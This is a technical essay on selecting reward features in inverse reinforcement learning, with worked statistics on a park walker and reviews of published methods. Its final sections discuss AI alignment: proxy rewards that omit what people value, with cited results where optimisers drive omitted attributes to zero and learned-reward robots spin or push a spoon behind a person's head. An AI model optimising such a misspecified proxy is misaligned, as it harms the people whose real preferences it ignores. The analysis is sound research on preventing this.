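All these rates assume independent choices and plenty of data per weight. If dependence inflates the gains by a factor of 2.5, as it seemed to on the walker's careful and careless days, AIC keeps about 19 of 50 irrelevant features and BIC about 6.5. Sur and Candès showed in 2019 that in logistic regression the gains from irrelevant features are also inflated when the number of weights is a sizeable fraction of the number of observations. With 50 weights and 300 choices, a backward search would therefore keep somewhat more irrelevant features than the formula predicts.

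### Weights and confidence intervals after selection

Features kept by a search tend to have exaggerated weights, even when the demonstrator cares about them. Suppose the walker avoids flower beds 55 per cent of the time, so that the true weight is −0.20. With 100 such choices, AIC keeps the feature only if she avoids the flower bed at least 58 times (or, rarely, at most 42 times). The fitted weight at 58 is −0.32, so any kept estimate with the right sign is at least 1.6 times the true weight. These estimates average about −0.44, more than twice the true weight.

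BIC makes fewer false inclusions but exaggerates the included weights more. It includes the feature only if there are at least 62 avoidances, and at 62 the fitted weight is −0.49, or 2.4 times the true value. The exaggeration matters when somebody uses the weights as trade-offs. The fitted reward implied that the walker would go 0.29 units out of her way to avoid a flower bed, but if she really avoids them 55 per cent of the time, the correct figure is about 0.14.

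Ordinary confidence intervals fail for the same reason. A 95 per cent interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, and an irrelevant feature's interval should include zero 95 per cent of the time. AIC keeps only estimates more than 1.41 standard errors from zero. Among the irrelevant features it keeps, the interval includes zero 68 per cent of the time. With BIC and 300 choices, the cut-off is 2.39 standard errors, so the interval for a kept feature never includes zero, and every irrelevant feature BIC keeps will look statistically significant.

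One correction is to condition on the selection, which means counting only the samples in which AIC would keep the feature. If a walker were indifferent to flower beds, AIC would keep the feature in 13.3 per cent of samples, and the split would be at least as uneven as 60 to 40 in 5.7 per cent. So 43 per cent of the samples where AIC keeps the feature are at least that uneven, which makes the flower-bed result unremarkable. Statisticians have derived similar corrections for some automatic searches, but these require the exact selection rule, which an analyst who has been adjusting features by eye can't supply.

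Splitting the data is simpler. The analyst selects features using some of the walks and estimates the weights and intervals from the rest. The intervals are then valid for the chosen model because the walks used to estimate them played no part in selecting it. The drawback is that selection and estimation each use less data.

The observer can also repeat the whole search on resampled data and report how often each feature is selected. If the observer repeatedly draws 100 choices of each kind at random, with replacement, AIC keeps length almost every time, the flower bed about 70 per cent of the time and the fence about 20 per cent. If choices within a walk are dependent, the observer should resample whole walks. These percentages measure how stable the selection is, not the probability that the walker cares about each feature.

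### Limiting the damage

The most reliable remedy is to consider fewer features and to write them down before looking at the choices. With three irrelevant candidates, AIC keeps 0.47 on average instead of 8. Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig (*Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?*, 2023) compared two rewards for human lane changes on a highway, a baseline and the same reward with one added feature, the unpredictability of the surrounding cars. They reported better results with the feature. Such a comparison is much less likely to favor a feature by chance than a search through 50 driving features, provided that the researchers did not first try and abandon several other definitions of unpredictability.

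An analyst could also ask a language model to suggest candidates or remove implausible ones. If the model is given only a description of the task, its list is like one that a human expert wrote in advance, and cutting 50 irrelevant candidates to 10 reduces AIC's false inclusions from about 8 to 1.6. If the model is also given the scores and proposes new features in response, each round is another step of the search. After ten rounds of ten proposals, the analyst has tried 100 features, even if the final list has only five. Pruning by plausibility also tends to remove unusual preferences that nobody would guess without watching the person.

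A stricter penalty helps when the list of candidates has to be long. BIC treats all feature sets as equally plausible beforehand. With 50 candidates, this means expecting about 25 to matter, because most of the possible sets contain about half the features. The extended BIC, which Chen and Chen proposed in 2008, can instead treat every size of set as equally plausible. In that form it adds 2 ln C(p, k) to the score, where C(p, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from p. The risk inflation criterion of Foster and George (1994) uses a penalty of 2 ln p per feature. The table shows what these penalties do with 50 irrelevant candidates, and how often each keeps the flower bed if the walker avoids it in 60 per cent of 100 choices.

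| Criterion | Gain in 2 ln L needed | Irrelevant features kept, of 50 | Keeps the flower bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2.00 | 7.9 | 70% |
| BIC, n = 300 | 5.70 | 0.85 | 38% |
| Risk inflation, p = 50 | 7.82 | 0.26 | 24% |
| Extended BIC, first feature | 13.53 | 0.01 | 4% |

Length has a gain of 38.55 and passes easily in every row. But when the candidate list is long, an analyst can detect weak preferences only by collecting more data.

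The remaining safeguard is to set aside a final test set of demonstrations until the search is over. The analyst then uses it once, to compare the selected reward with a simple alternative. If the analyst changes the features because the result is disappointing, the test set has become part of the search.

However, a small test set can't reliably show whether a feature with a small effect improves the model. Suppose the walker avoids flower beds 60 per cent of the time and the analyst has found exactly the right weight. On 100 new flower-bed choices, the feature raises the log-likelihood by 2.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.0, but in about 18 per cent of such tests it would lower the log-likelihood and wrongly appear to hurt. With 400 choices, this falls to about 2 per cent.

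### Cross-validated likelihood

Cross-validation gets more use out of limited data. The analyst divides the demonstrations into K folds, fits the reward to all but one, and records the log-probability that the fitted reward gives to the fold left out. The analyst repeats this for every fold, adds the results to get a held-out log-likelihood, and chooses the feature set with the highest total. This method doesn't require counting parameters or specifying a penalty, because a useless weight lowers the score by itself.

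The flower bed shows how closely this can match AIC. Leaving out one choice at a time, the model predicts each avoidance with probability 59/99 and each crossing with probability 39/99. The total log-likelihood is

60 ln(59/99) + 40 ln(39/99) = −68.32,

compared with −69.31 for a model without the feature. Doubling the difference gives an improvement of 1.99, and AIC's improvement was 2.03. For the fence, leave-one-out cross-validation gives a loss of 1.67, compared with AIC's 1.64. Stone showed in 1977 that the two methods agree in large samples when the model is correct.

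They differ when the choices are dependent. If the analyst leaves out whole walks instead of single choices, the ten walks with careful and careless days give a total of −69.94. Including the flower bed now makes the predictions worse by 1.26 on the doubled scale, so cross-validation drops it. This agrees with QAIC and Takeuchi's criterion but doesn't require estimating an inflation factor or a matrix. The folds should match the intended use, so the analyst should leave out walks to predict the same walker on another day and people to predict a new walker.

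Cross-validation is also safer when AIC's assumptions fail, as they seemed to for the averaged-regret model of Swedish drivers. But it is slow. A forward search through 20 candidates with ten folds can take 2,110 fits, and the shortcut for ranking features still requires refitting in each fold.

Cross-validation does not prevent the search from overfitting either. Leave-one-out keeps an irrelevant feature about as often as AIC does, so it would also keep about 8 of 50. Shao proved in 1993 that cross-validation for linear regression becomes consistent only if the share of the data left out approaches 100 per cent as the sample grows. The winning set's score is also too optimistic, because it is the best of many noisy scores. To correct for this, the analyst has to repeat the entire search for each fold, including any screening or ranking of candidates, using only the data outside that fold,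 and then test the resulting set on the fold left out.

### Building features from simpler ones

Sometimes the relevant feature is a combination of features on the list. A driver may be happy to speed or to be near a police car, but not both at once. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) introduced FIRL, a method that builds such combinations. The analyst supplies many simple component features, and FIRL forms logical conjunctions of those that seem relevant to the demonstrated policy.

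FIRL alternates between two steps. It first solves a quadratic program (an optimisation with a quadratic objective and linear constraints) to find a reward that fits the demonstrations while staying close to what the current features can express. It then fits a regression tree to that reward. The tree splits states by yes-or-no questions about the component features, and each leaf is a conjunction, such as "in the right lane and faster than speed 2", which becomes a feature for the next round. FIRL merges leaves when the simpler tree still fits well enough. The tolerance used for this pruning serves as the complexity penalty and doesn't require a likelihood.

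Levine and colleagues tested this on a simulated highway. A "lawful" driver went fast but avoided speeding in the right lane. They compared FIRL with Abbeel and Ng's method, maximum-margin planning, and a version of maximum-margin planning that adds new features by boosting (training classifiers on the existing features) but doesn't select among them.

| Method | Wrong actions | Distance from the driver's feature averages | Average speed |
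|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful driver | 0% | 0 | 2.410 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| Boosting, started from one relevant feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 |
| Boosting, started from all features | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 |
| Maximum-margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 |

Adding constructed features without removing any did not improve maximum-margin planning, which Levine and colleagues attribute to the number of irrelevant features. Starting the boosting from a single relevant feature recovered the correct average speed, but the resulting driver still sometimes sped in the right lane. The percentages of wrong actions are less informative than they look, because maximum-margin planning's error rate was only four percentage points higher than FIRL's, yet its driver soon slowed to a crawl and stayed there.

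FIRL's tree puts each state in exactly one leaf, so only one of the tree's features can apply at a time, and expressing a simple rule can take many features. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) lets several conjunctions apply at once and replaces the pruning rule with a prior distribution.

Their prior is the Indian buffet process, which assigns the simple features to conjunctions one at a time. The first feature goes into a random number of conjunctions, α on average. The m-th goes into each existing conjunction with a probability equal to the number of features already in it divided by m, and then starts α/m new ones on average. With M simple features, the expected number of conjunctions is α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M), which is only 5.4 for α = 1 and M = 128. This is a strong preference for simplicity, since each of the 128 features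 can appear in a conjunction, appear negated or be absent, which makes 3¹²⁸, or about 10⁶¹, conjunctions possible. A sampling algorithm then draws combinations of features and weights in proportion to their posterior probability, using the older Bayesian IRL rule for turning rewards into action probabilities.

In one test, an agent moved around a 32 × 32 grid of coloured objects. It received a reward of 1 when it was within 3 squares of colour 1 and within 2 squares of colour 2, −2 when it met only the first condition, and 0 elsewhere. Choi and Kim's method found four features to FIRL's 21, and its policies earned more of the true reward than FIRL's.

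Although the list is short and readable, two of its four features are false inclusions, because they refer to colour 3, which had no effect on the true reward. Under the published weights, a bad square counts about −2.2 times as much as a good one when an object of colour 3 is within 9 squares, and −1.3 times as much otherwise. The true ratio is −2 everywhere.

Choi and Kim also predicted the routes of San Francisco taxi drivers, using five-fold cross-validation on 500 trips over a network of 20,531 road segments.

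| Method | Turns predicted | Share of route distance predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.1% | 32.9% |
| Maximum entropy IRL, all simple features | 80.3% | 42.8% |
| Weights set by a simple counting rule | 83.8% | 43.4% |
| Bayesian IRL, all simple features | 85.0% | 46.9% |
| Constructed features | 86.3% | 48.7% |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, which use the same rule for action probabilities. Constructing features added 1.3 points for turns and 1.8 for routes. If the published standard errors are independent, the gain for turns is about twice its standard error and the gain for routes about one and a half times. The learned features are easy to read. The largest penalty is on hard left turns, and another conjunction penalises most turns on highways except soft right turns, which Choi and Kim interpret as taking an exit ramp.

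Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct reward features from the demonstrations instead of starting with a list of candidates. They first fit a policy to the demonstrations by ordinary imitation. They then compute all the value functions for which small changes in the policy's parameters bring no improvement, convert these into reward features, and choose the combination that most heavily penalises departures from the demonstrated policy.

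In this method, the risk of overfitting shifts to the policy model. Metelli and colleagues warn that a policy with many parameters can lead to an overfitted reward, while a simpler one forces the reward to generalise. An analyst could use AIC to choose the policy model, since the policy model has an ordinary likelihood. But the resulting features are numerical patterns over states and actions, and they may not be interpretable.

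### Shrinking weights to zero

An L1 penalty selects features and fits weights at the same time. Instead of maximising ln L, the analyst maximises

ln L − λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_p|),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a small weight, the penalty rises in proportion to the weight's size, so moving away from zero is worthwhile only if the likelihood improves fast enough. A feature stays out when the gap between its observed and expected counts is less than λ. In the park, with all weights at zero, these gaps are 30, 10 and 3.

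| λ | Length (per unit saved) | Flower bed | Fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | −0.405 | 0.120 |
| 5 | 1.099 | −0.201 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.754 | 0 | 0 |

A λ of about 7 selects the same features here as AIC, and one of about 12 matches BIC. The analyst fits the model once for each value of λ instead of searching over 2^p feature sets, and usually picks λ by cross-validation.

Such penalties have a long history in IRL. Brown University (2024) lecture slides on Ng and Russell's original formulation include a penalty on the size of the reward, for when a sparse reward (one that is zero in most states) is preferable. *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues, 2013) uses an L1 penalty to choose among features for robot movements. Its objective is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck at an inferior local optimum, and the demonstrations need only be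 locally optimal. The paper applies the method to choosing a posture when many joint positions put the hand in the same place, and to planning grasping movements. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Inverse Optimal Control* page, the group wanted to specify a broad range of features and let the penalty select among them.

L1 penalties shrink the weights of the features they keep. This partly offsets the exaggeration that selection causes, but it also shrinks the weights of strong features that didn't need correcting, and it changes the trade-offs between features. At λ = 5, the walker's fitted dislike of a flower bed is equivalent to 0.18 units of length, down from 0.29. Analysts who want to estimate trade-offs or compute an AIC score should refit the selected features without the penalty.

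The result also depends on the features' units. Measuring a route in metres instead of kilometres makes its weight a thousand times smaller, which almost removes the penalty on it, so analysts usually rescale features to have the same spread. Strongly correlated features are also a problem for an L1 fit. It can find the length-and-shade pair that forward search missed, but on rescaled features it does so only when λ is below 2.7, and with a penalty that weak the fit would also have included the fence.

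*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, by Levine, Popović and Koltun, describes a softer kind of feature selection. The reward is a nonlinear function, and each feature has a parameter for how quickly the reward changes with it. If that parameter goes to zero, the feature no longer matters. The training objective has terms that reward fit and penalise complexity, so the relevant features are picked out during training. In Choi and Kim's experiments, the method beat FIRL and roughly matched their own, doing slightly better on the highway task and worse when the demonstrations were noisy. The resulting reward isn't a weighted sum that a person can read.

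### Ranking features one at a time

Fitting IRL even a few dozen times is too slow when every fit requires training a robot. The feature selection method of Baimukashev and colleagues avoids running IRL during the search. In maximum entropy IRL with predictable outcomes, the log-probability of a trajectory is its reward minus ln Z. If trajectories start from the same place, ln Z is the same for all of them, so features that belong in the reward should be correlated with the log-probability.

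The method therefore uses kernel density estimation, a smoothing technique, to estimate each demonstrated trajectory's probability from how densely the demonstrations cover its states. It then tests each candidate feature separately for a linear relationship with those estimates, using an F-statistic that compares the variation the feature explains with the variation it leaves unexplained. For N trajectories and a correlation of ρ between the feature and the estimates, the F-statistic is (N − 2)ρ²/(1 − ρ²). The method keeps the features with the highest F-statistics and runs IRL once on those.

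The original version used polynomials up to squares and treated successive states as independent. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024) adds cubic terms to the candidates and makes the probability of each state depend on the previous one. It also adds poor trajectories with low probability labels, so that the features can separate good behaviour from bad. The paper tests the method on four simulated robots that had to move forward without using too much force. The table gives the true reward that trained agents earned, and higher is better.

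| Robot | State variables only | Hand-picked | Selected | Adversarial IRL | Agent trained on the true reward | Features selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,222 | 975 | 2,110 | 1,289 | 2,901 | 10 |
| Walker2d | 1,157 | 1,233 | 3,108 | 1,856 | 4,242 | 16 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,923 | 4,991 | 5,514 | 5,264 | 6,806 | 12 |
| Ant | 1,681 | 1,095 | 2,236 | −1,189 | 1,970 | 20 |

The selected features did best on every robot and had far fewer parameters to fit than the adversarial method's neural network, which had 609. On Ant, the scores varied by almost 1,000 between runs, so the apparent win over the true reward means little. Forward speed is prominent in the recovered reward for HalfCheetah, and doubling one of its weights raised the robot's average speed from 0.12 to 0.17. For this robot, the recovered and true rewards had a correlation of 0.78 across 150 trajectories.

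These results support selecting features over hand-picking them, but they don't show that selection beats using every candidate, because the comparison didn't include the full set. In Baimukashev and colleagues' earlier experiments, the selected set reproduced the demonstrator's distribution of states more closely than the full set did on the two tasks where both earned about the same reward. All the demonstrators in both papers were trained programs. The robots' starting positions varied at random, so ln Z wasn't really constant.

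Ranking features separately can also select the wrong ones. It would miss length and shade in the sunny park, since neither predicts much alone, and it would keep both distance and time when they duplicate each other.

A method that always chooses a fixed number of top features will choose some even when none are any good. Ant has 27 state variables, which make 4,059 polynomial terms up to cubes. If all of these terms were irrelevant and independent, the best 20 would still have correlations of roughly 0.23 or more with the labels from 150 trajectories. Baimukashev and colleagues used cross-validation and the added poor trajectories to reduce this kind of overfitting, and they defend evaluating features one at a time as a practical choice when candidates far outnumber trajectories. That approach seems right for a first screening, but it is too crude for deciding whether a particular feature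 belongs in a person's reward.

### Penalising the whole class of rewards

Structural risk minimisation, which Qu and colleagues adapted to IRL, replaces both parts of AIC. The policy gradient, which is zero if the demonstrated policy is optimal for the proposed reward, takes the place of −ln L. An upper bound on the Rademacher complexity of the class of rewards takes the place of the count of weights. For a weighted sum of features with non-negative weights that add up to 1, the bound for each time step is

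(Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φ_q)/√M,

where M is the number of trajectories, q the number of features and Φ the largest size each feature reaches in the data.

The experiment used a simple control system whose true reward contained squared states and squared actions. It compared five nested classes, starting with linear terms and adding squared states, squared actions, cubed states and cubed actions in turn. With 1,000 trajectories, the average gradient error fell until the third class, the first to contain the true reward, and then hardly changed. The penalty kept rising, so the sum of the error and the penalty was lowest at the third class. Over 50 trials, the method usually chose that class and occasionally a simpler one.

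When the data quadruples, AIC's penalty per observation falls to a quarter of its size, while the Rademacher penalty falls only to half. The Rademacher penalty is therefore more conservative than both AIC and BIC in large samples. It is also larger for features with large values, so changing a feature's units changes the penalty, unlike with AIC.

Even after a search among many classes, the method guarantees with high probability that the selected reward's true error is within a stated margin of the best trade-off available. One part of the margin grows with the number of classes C as the square root of ln(4(C + 1)/δ), where δ is the permitted chance of failure. At δ = 0.05, going from 5 classes to all 1,048,576 subsets of 20 features makes this part only 1.7 times larger. But the algorithm still has to fit every class, and such guarantees tend to be much looser than actual performance. The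 analyst must also know the form of the demonstrator's policy, which was easy in a simulation Qu and colleagues designed but is much harder with a walker.

### Choosing a method

None of these experiments compared its method with AIC or BIC, so the last column of the table is based on how the methods work rather than on measured results.

| Method | What it needs | What it penalises | When it should beat AIC |
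|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions (Levine and colleagues) | Simple yes-or-no features and a model of the environment | Size of the regression tree | Preferences depend on combinations and no likelihood is available |
| Bayesian conjunctions (Choi and Kim) | The same, plus a likelihood and priors | Number of conjunctions and of simple features used, through the prior | There are too many combinations to list and the analyst can defend a prior |
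| L1 penalty (Kalakrishnan and colleagues) | A likelihood, rescaled features and a choice of λ | Total size of the weights | There are too many candidates for a search and only a few matter |
| F-statistics (Baimukashev and colleagues) | Enough trajectories to estimate their probabilities | Nothing directly; the analyst limits the number of features | Each IRL fit is very expensive |
| Structural risk (Qu and colleagues) | The form of the policy and a short list of classes | Richness of the whole class | There is no usable likelihood and a worst-case guarantee matters |
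| Cross-validated likelihood | Independent groups of demonstrations and many refits | Poor prediction of the groups left out | Choices are dependent, k is hard to count or the model is misspecified |

For a walker with 20 candidate features and a proper likelihood, cross-validation is the only one of these methods that clearly improves on AIC without changing what the reward can express. A sensible compromise is to use AIC and the score test to narrow the 20 features to a handful of sets, then compare those sets by cross-validation, leaving out whole walks. The L1 penalty becomes attractive at a few hundred candidates. Constructing conjunctions makes sense only if the analyst has reason to think the walker's dislikes interact, for example, if she minds flower beds only when somebody is watching.

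## When the best-scoring reward is not what the demonstrator values

AIC, BIC and cross-validation all judge a reward by how well it predicts the recorded behaviour, or more behaviour of the same kind. That is enough for predicting which way the walker will go tomorrow. It may not be enough for an agent that plans her routes, because the agent will look for the route with the highest reward, perhaps in another park and among routes she was never offered. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) makes much the same distinction. The inferred preferences must match the person's real intentions if IRL is used to find out what the person wants, but if it is used to imitate the person, they only need to help the imitation.

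AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on what people actually want, needs IRL for the second purpose. Akaike and Schwarz didn't design their criteria for that purpose, and the feature set with the best score can still give a reward that is bad to optimise.

### Weak preferences under strong optimisation

The reward BIC selects for the walker contains only length. Suppose an agent using this reward finds a shortcut that saves 0.1 units of length but crosses five flower beds. The shortcut raises the reward by 0.1 × 1.386 = 0.139, so the agent takes it. Under the fitted reward that also includes flower beds, the same shortcut changes the reward by 0.139 − 5 × 0.405 = −1.89. With these weights, the walker would walk about 1.46 extra units to avoid the five beds, far more than the 0.1 units the shortcut saves.

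The flower bed hardly affects the likelihood because the gain from including a weak feature depends on the square of its weight. When two routes differ by one unit of a feature with a small weight w, including the feature raises the expected log-likelihood by about w²/8 per choice, which is 0.020 for the flower bed. The damage an agent can do by ignoring the feature is proportional to w times the amount of the feature it can encounter. AIC keeps the flower bed here, but it can drop weaker dislikes. With a weight of −0.1, the walker would have to make about 800 such choices before the real effect added 2 to twice the log-likelihood, enough to offset AIC's penalty for the extra weight. Yet a route across 20 beds would reduce her reward by 2 units.

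Optimisation also removes the randomness in the walker's own choices. Under the choice rule used for fitting, a gain of 0.139 gives the shortcut a 53 per cent chance of being chosen, whereas an optimising agent takes it every time. The recorded choices never involved more than one bed, so even the figure of −1.89 relies on an untested assumption that five beds are five times as bad as one. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, point out that some environments amplify small disagreements between a learned reward and the true one. They conclude that bounding the resulting loss of performance requires some knowledge of where the agent will act.

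Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain conditions, leaving something a person values out of a robot's objective is bound to hurt her. In their model, the person cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility is continuous and rises with each of them. Resources are limited by a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and rises with every attribute. The robot maximizes a proxy utility that depends on only some of the attributes, subject to this constraint. Their first theorem is that if the proxy is continuous and rises with each attribute it includes, and the world settles into a final state, then every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could give up more of that attribute to get more of what the proxy measures.

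Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four must add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 2 and the other two at 6.78, for a total utility of 17.6, and then maximises only a proxy, revenue plus engagement. If revenue and engagement stay equal to each other, as do diversity and well-being, utility first rises to 20, when all four equal 5. Anyone who stopped checking there would think the proxy was working well. Utility then falls to 14.1, as revenue and engagement reach 7.07 and diversity and well-being reach zero.

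Under the second theorem, the robot eventually drives the person's utility below any given level u, although utility may recover between falls if the proxy has no limit to approach. The theorem requires two conditions. First, for every u, the set of states that are both feasible and at least as good as u must be compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The content example doesn't quite fit, because squaring makes negative values use up resources too, so the loss stops at 14.1.

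Compactness also fails for the simplest rewards in IRL. If utility and the constraint are both weighted sums of the attributes, a person who values distance more than flowers per unit of resources keeps gaining, however many flowers the agent trades away. The theorem needs some curvature, for example if each further flower bed lost matters more than the one before. The NeurIPS meta-review of the paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), judges the results interesting but says that the conditions were "not very transparent" and records doubts about how well the results apply to current real-world settings. The example of the walker's shortcut doesn't depend on the theorem, because it needs only a single bad trade.

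Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest good remedies for the problem they identify. One is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute constant. A suitable proxy then agrees exactly with true utility, so a gain in one is a gain in the other. They admit that this is hard when the omitted attributes are many and unknown. An analyst who has searched through candidate features has at least a partial list of them in the features the search rejected. An agent that kept those features within their recorded ranges would refuse the five-bed shortcut.

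Their other reply is to include the attributes the person cares most about at the moment. They measure this by an attribute's sensitivity, which is the extra utility from a little more of it divided by the extra resources it uses. Suppose the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, and the robot gives up omitted ones only to gain more of these. If utility is also concave and the constraint convex (roughly, each further gain adds less utility and uses more resources), small enough improvements in the proxy improve true utility. The person can keep updating the proxy as the sensitivities change. But information criteria don't rank features by sensitivity. The gain in likelihood from adding a feature depends on how much it varied in the recorded choices as well as on how much the demonstrator cares about it, so a feature the demonstrator values highly can still score badly if it varied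 little.

### Preferences that never came up

Suppose the walker would never cross the park's pond when it is frozen, but the pond didn't freeze while the observer was recording. The feature "crosses ice" is zero for every available route, so including it changes neither ln L nor the rank used for k. No criterion gives the analyst a reason to include it, however strongly the walker prefers to avoid ice.

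Another thousand summer walks would not change the result, but a few relevant choices would. If the walker always refuses the ice, each refusal raises twice the log-likelihood gain by 2 ln 2 = 1.39, so AIC would keep the feature after two refusals and BIC after five. The best-fitting weight would be minus infinity, so the large-sample arguments behind both criteria wouldn't apply, but the selected reward would still keep an agent off the ice.

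Staying well away from the pond is also a choice, and in a full MDP the likelihood includes it if the model includes the paths leading there. So the result depends on which options the analyst thinks the demonstrator had. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, Steinhardt and Evans warn that an analyst who wrongly assumes someone could take an action may infer that she strongly values not taking it. If a gate was locked on 20 recorded walks and the analyst thought it was open, the walker would seem to have refused it 20 times. The gate feature's gain would be 27.7, enough for AIC or BIC to keep it. Rebula, Schaal and colleagues (2021) describe the same problem in *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking*, where a physical constraint missing from the model can look like a preference.

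As with other weights that the data don't determine, the best remedy is to watch the demonstrator in a different environment. But an observer can't make a pond freeze, and testing a walker on thin ice could be dangerous. An easier precaution is to keep one list of candidate features that never varied and another of those that varied but made no difference. The painted fence goes on the list of features that made no difference, because the walker had 100 chances to show a preference about it. The ice never varied, but an analyst who already knows that people avoid thin ice can put a weight on it without any support from the likelihood.

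### Features that stand in for other features

Suppose a walker likes shade and takes the shadier of two routes 70 per cent of the time. In 95 of 100 choices recorded in one park, the shady route is also the gravel one, and in the other five the gravel route is sunny. If the observer never recorded shade, gravel takes its place in the reward. The walker chooses gravel about 68 times, so including it raises twice the log-likelihood by 13, and both AIC and BIC keep it. In another park, where the gravel paths are sunny, an agent using this reward leads her into the sun every time.

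Adding shade to the candidates helps, but gravel can still score better. Reward functions with shade alone and gravel alone have the same number of weights, so the one that fits better gets the better score. The 95 ordinary choices count equally for both, so the comparison depends on the five exceptions. There is about an 84 per cent chance that she follows the shade in at least three of them; otherwise gravel scores better. Unlike a feature wrongly included by chance, gravel also predicts well on new walks in the same park, so held-out data from that park would not reveal the error.

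*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes agents trained on levels of the video game *CoinRun* where the coin is always on the right. These agents can learn the wrong goal, confusing running to the right with getting the coin, even though they received the true reward during training. An observer watching a coin-seeking player in the same levels would have a similar problem, since "move right" and "get the coin" would predict almost the same behaviour.

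Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested how bad the results of such a confusion can be. They learned rewards from comparisons between pairs of trajectories instead of from demonstrations. But they gave the probability that trajectory B beats trajectory A as exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))), the same formula as for the walker choosing between two routes, and they too fitted it by maximum likelihood. They used a known true reward to generate 52,326 comparisons for each task, then trained simulated robots on the learned reward and compared them with robots trained on the true one.

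| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success, trained on the learned reward | Success, trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target with an arm | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the bad behaviour above the good, so poor training of the robots doesn't explain the failures. In the reaching task, an arm that folded up and spun rapidly scored 45.0 under the learned reward, compared with 3.4 for the robot trained on the true reward.

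Because most of the feeding robot's training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, the signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth was nearly as informative as the distance between them. The learned reward relied on the signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot brought the spoon towards the head and even behind it. The held-out comparisons came from the same kind of trajectory and could hardly reveal the error.

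Tien and colleagues' results partly support feature selection. The true reward in the reaching task depended only on the distance to the target and the size of the action. When they removed the irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, the robot's performance improved drastically and accuracy on held-out comparisons improved slightly. An information criterion might therefore have detected some of the benefit. Across their experiments, however, held-out accuracy was a poor guide to performance, and higher accuracy sometimes went with worse behaviour. They put more emphasis on data that cover a wider range of situations, which in the park would mean more walks where gravel and shade don't occur together.

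Rebula and colleagues found something similar using a simulated five-segment walking figure that minimised a weighted sum of three costs: knee torque, hip torque, and how fast the torques changed. When they tried to recover the weights from a single step under ideal conditions, the average error was below 1 per cent. They then added three false candidates (the torso's angle, the height of the swinging foot, and how far the step length was from a set value). For one of the four weightings they tried, the fitted cost function gave substantial weight to false candidates. The search had earlier tried weights close to the true ones but discarded them because the false costs reproduced the step slightly better.

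The exact true weights should have reproduced the step perfectly, so the false costs won only because the search did not quite reach those weights, which is still a realistic way to go wrong. Adding random noise to the recorded step produced the worst match to the movement of any condition, yet the recovered weights were closer to the truth than under any other disturbance. Including false candidates produced a much better match but the least accurate weights. Ranking these fits by how well they reproduced the movement would therefore have placed the least accurate reward above a far more accurate one.

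As a remedy, Rebula and colleagues suggest leaving out one cost at a time and checking how consistent the remaining weights are across conditions. This is a stricter test of a feature than whether it predicts well. If gravel is a proxy for shade, its weight should change between parks, while the weight on shade should stay about the same.

### Mistakes that look like values

So far the walker's choices have been somewhat random but not systematically wrong. Suppose instead that she overestimates the length of any path with a bend by half a unit. Between a bent path and a straight one of equal length, she then chooses the straight one two times in three, because exp(0.5 × 1.386) is 2. After 100 such choices, twice the log-likelihood gain from a "bend" feature is about 11.8, so AIC and BIC both keep it. The feature does improve predictions of her choices, but she doesn't mind bends and only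 wants a shorter walk. An agent with this reward will make her walk up to half a unit farther to avoid a bend.

The model is misspecified because it assumes she knows the lengths. Steinhardt and Evans give several similar examples. Someone walks to a café that has already closed, and an analyst who assumes she knew its hours infers that she likes going for walks. Someone takes a drug that is widely known not to work. She may have a false belief about it, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects. Each explanation of the same action implies different preferences.

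They also worked through an example of procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. Because finishing late carries a small penalty, a fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never. After six days, a model that assumes noisy rationality therefore assigns a very high probability to Alice not caring enough about the task to do it. When she finally does it, the estimate returns to roughly where it began, because the model can only account for the whole sequence as noise. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give the present too much weight, never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

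Procrastination leaves a recognisable pattern, so an analyst can include the bias as another candidate and use AIC to judge whether the extra parameter is worthwhile. AIC can't distinguish "she dislikes bends" from "she thinks bends add half a unit" as explanations of the walker's choices, because both predict exactly the same choices in the data with one parameter each. The observer needs other evidence, such as what the walker does when she has a map marked with distances.

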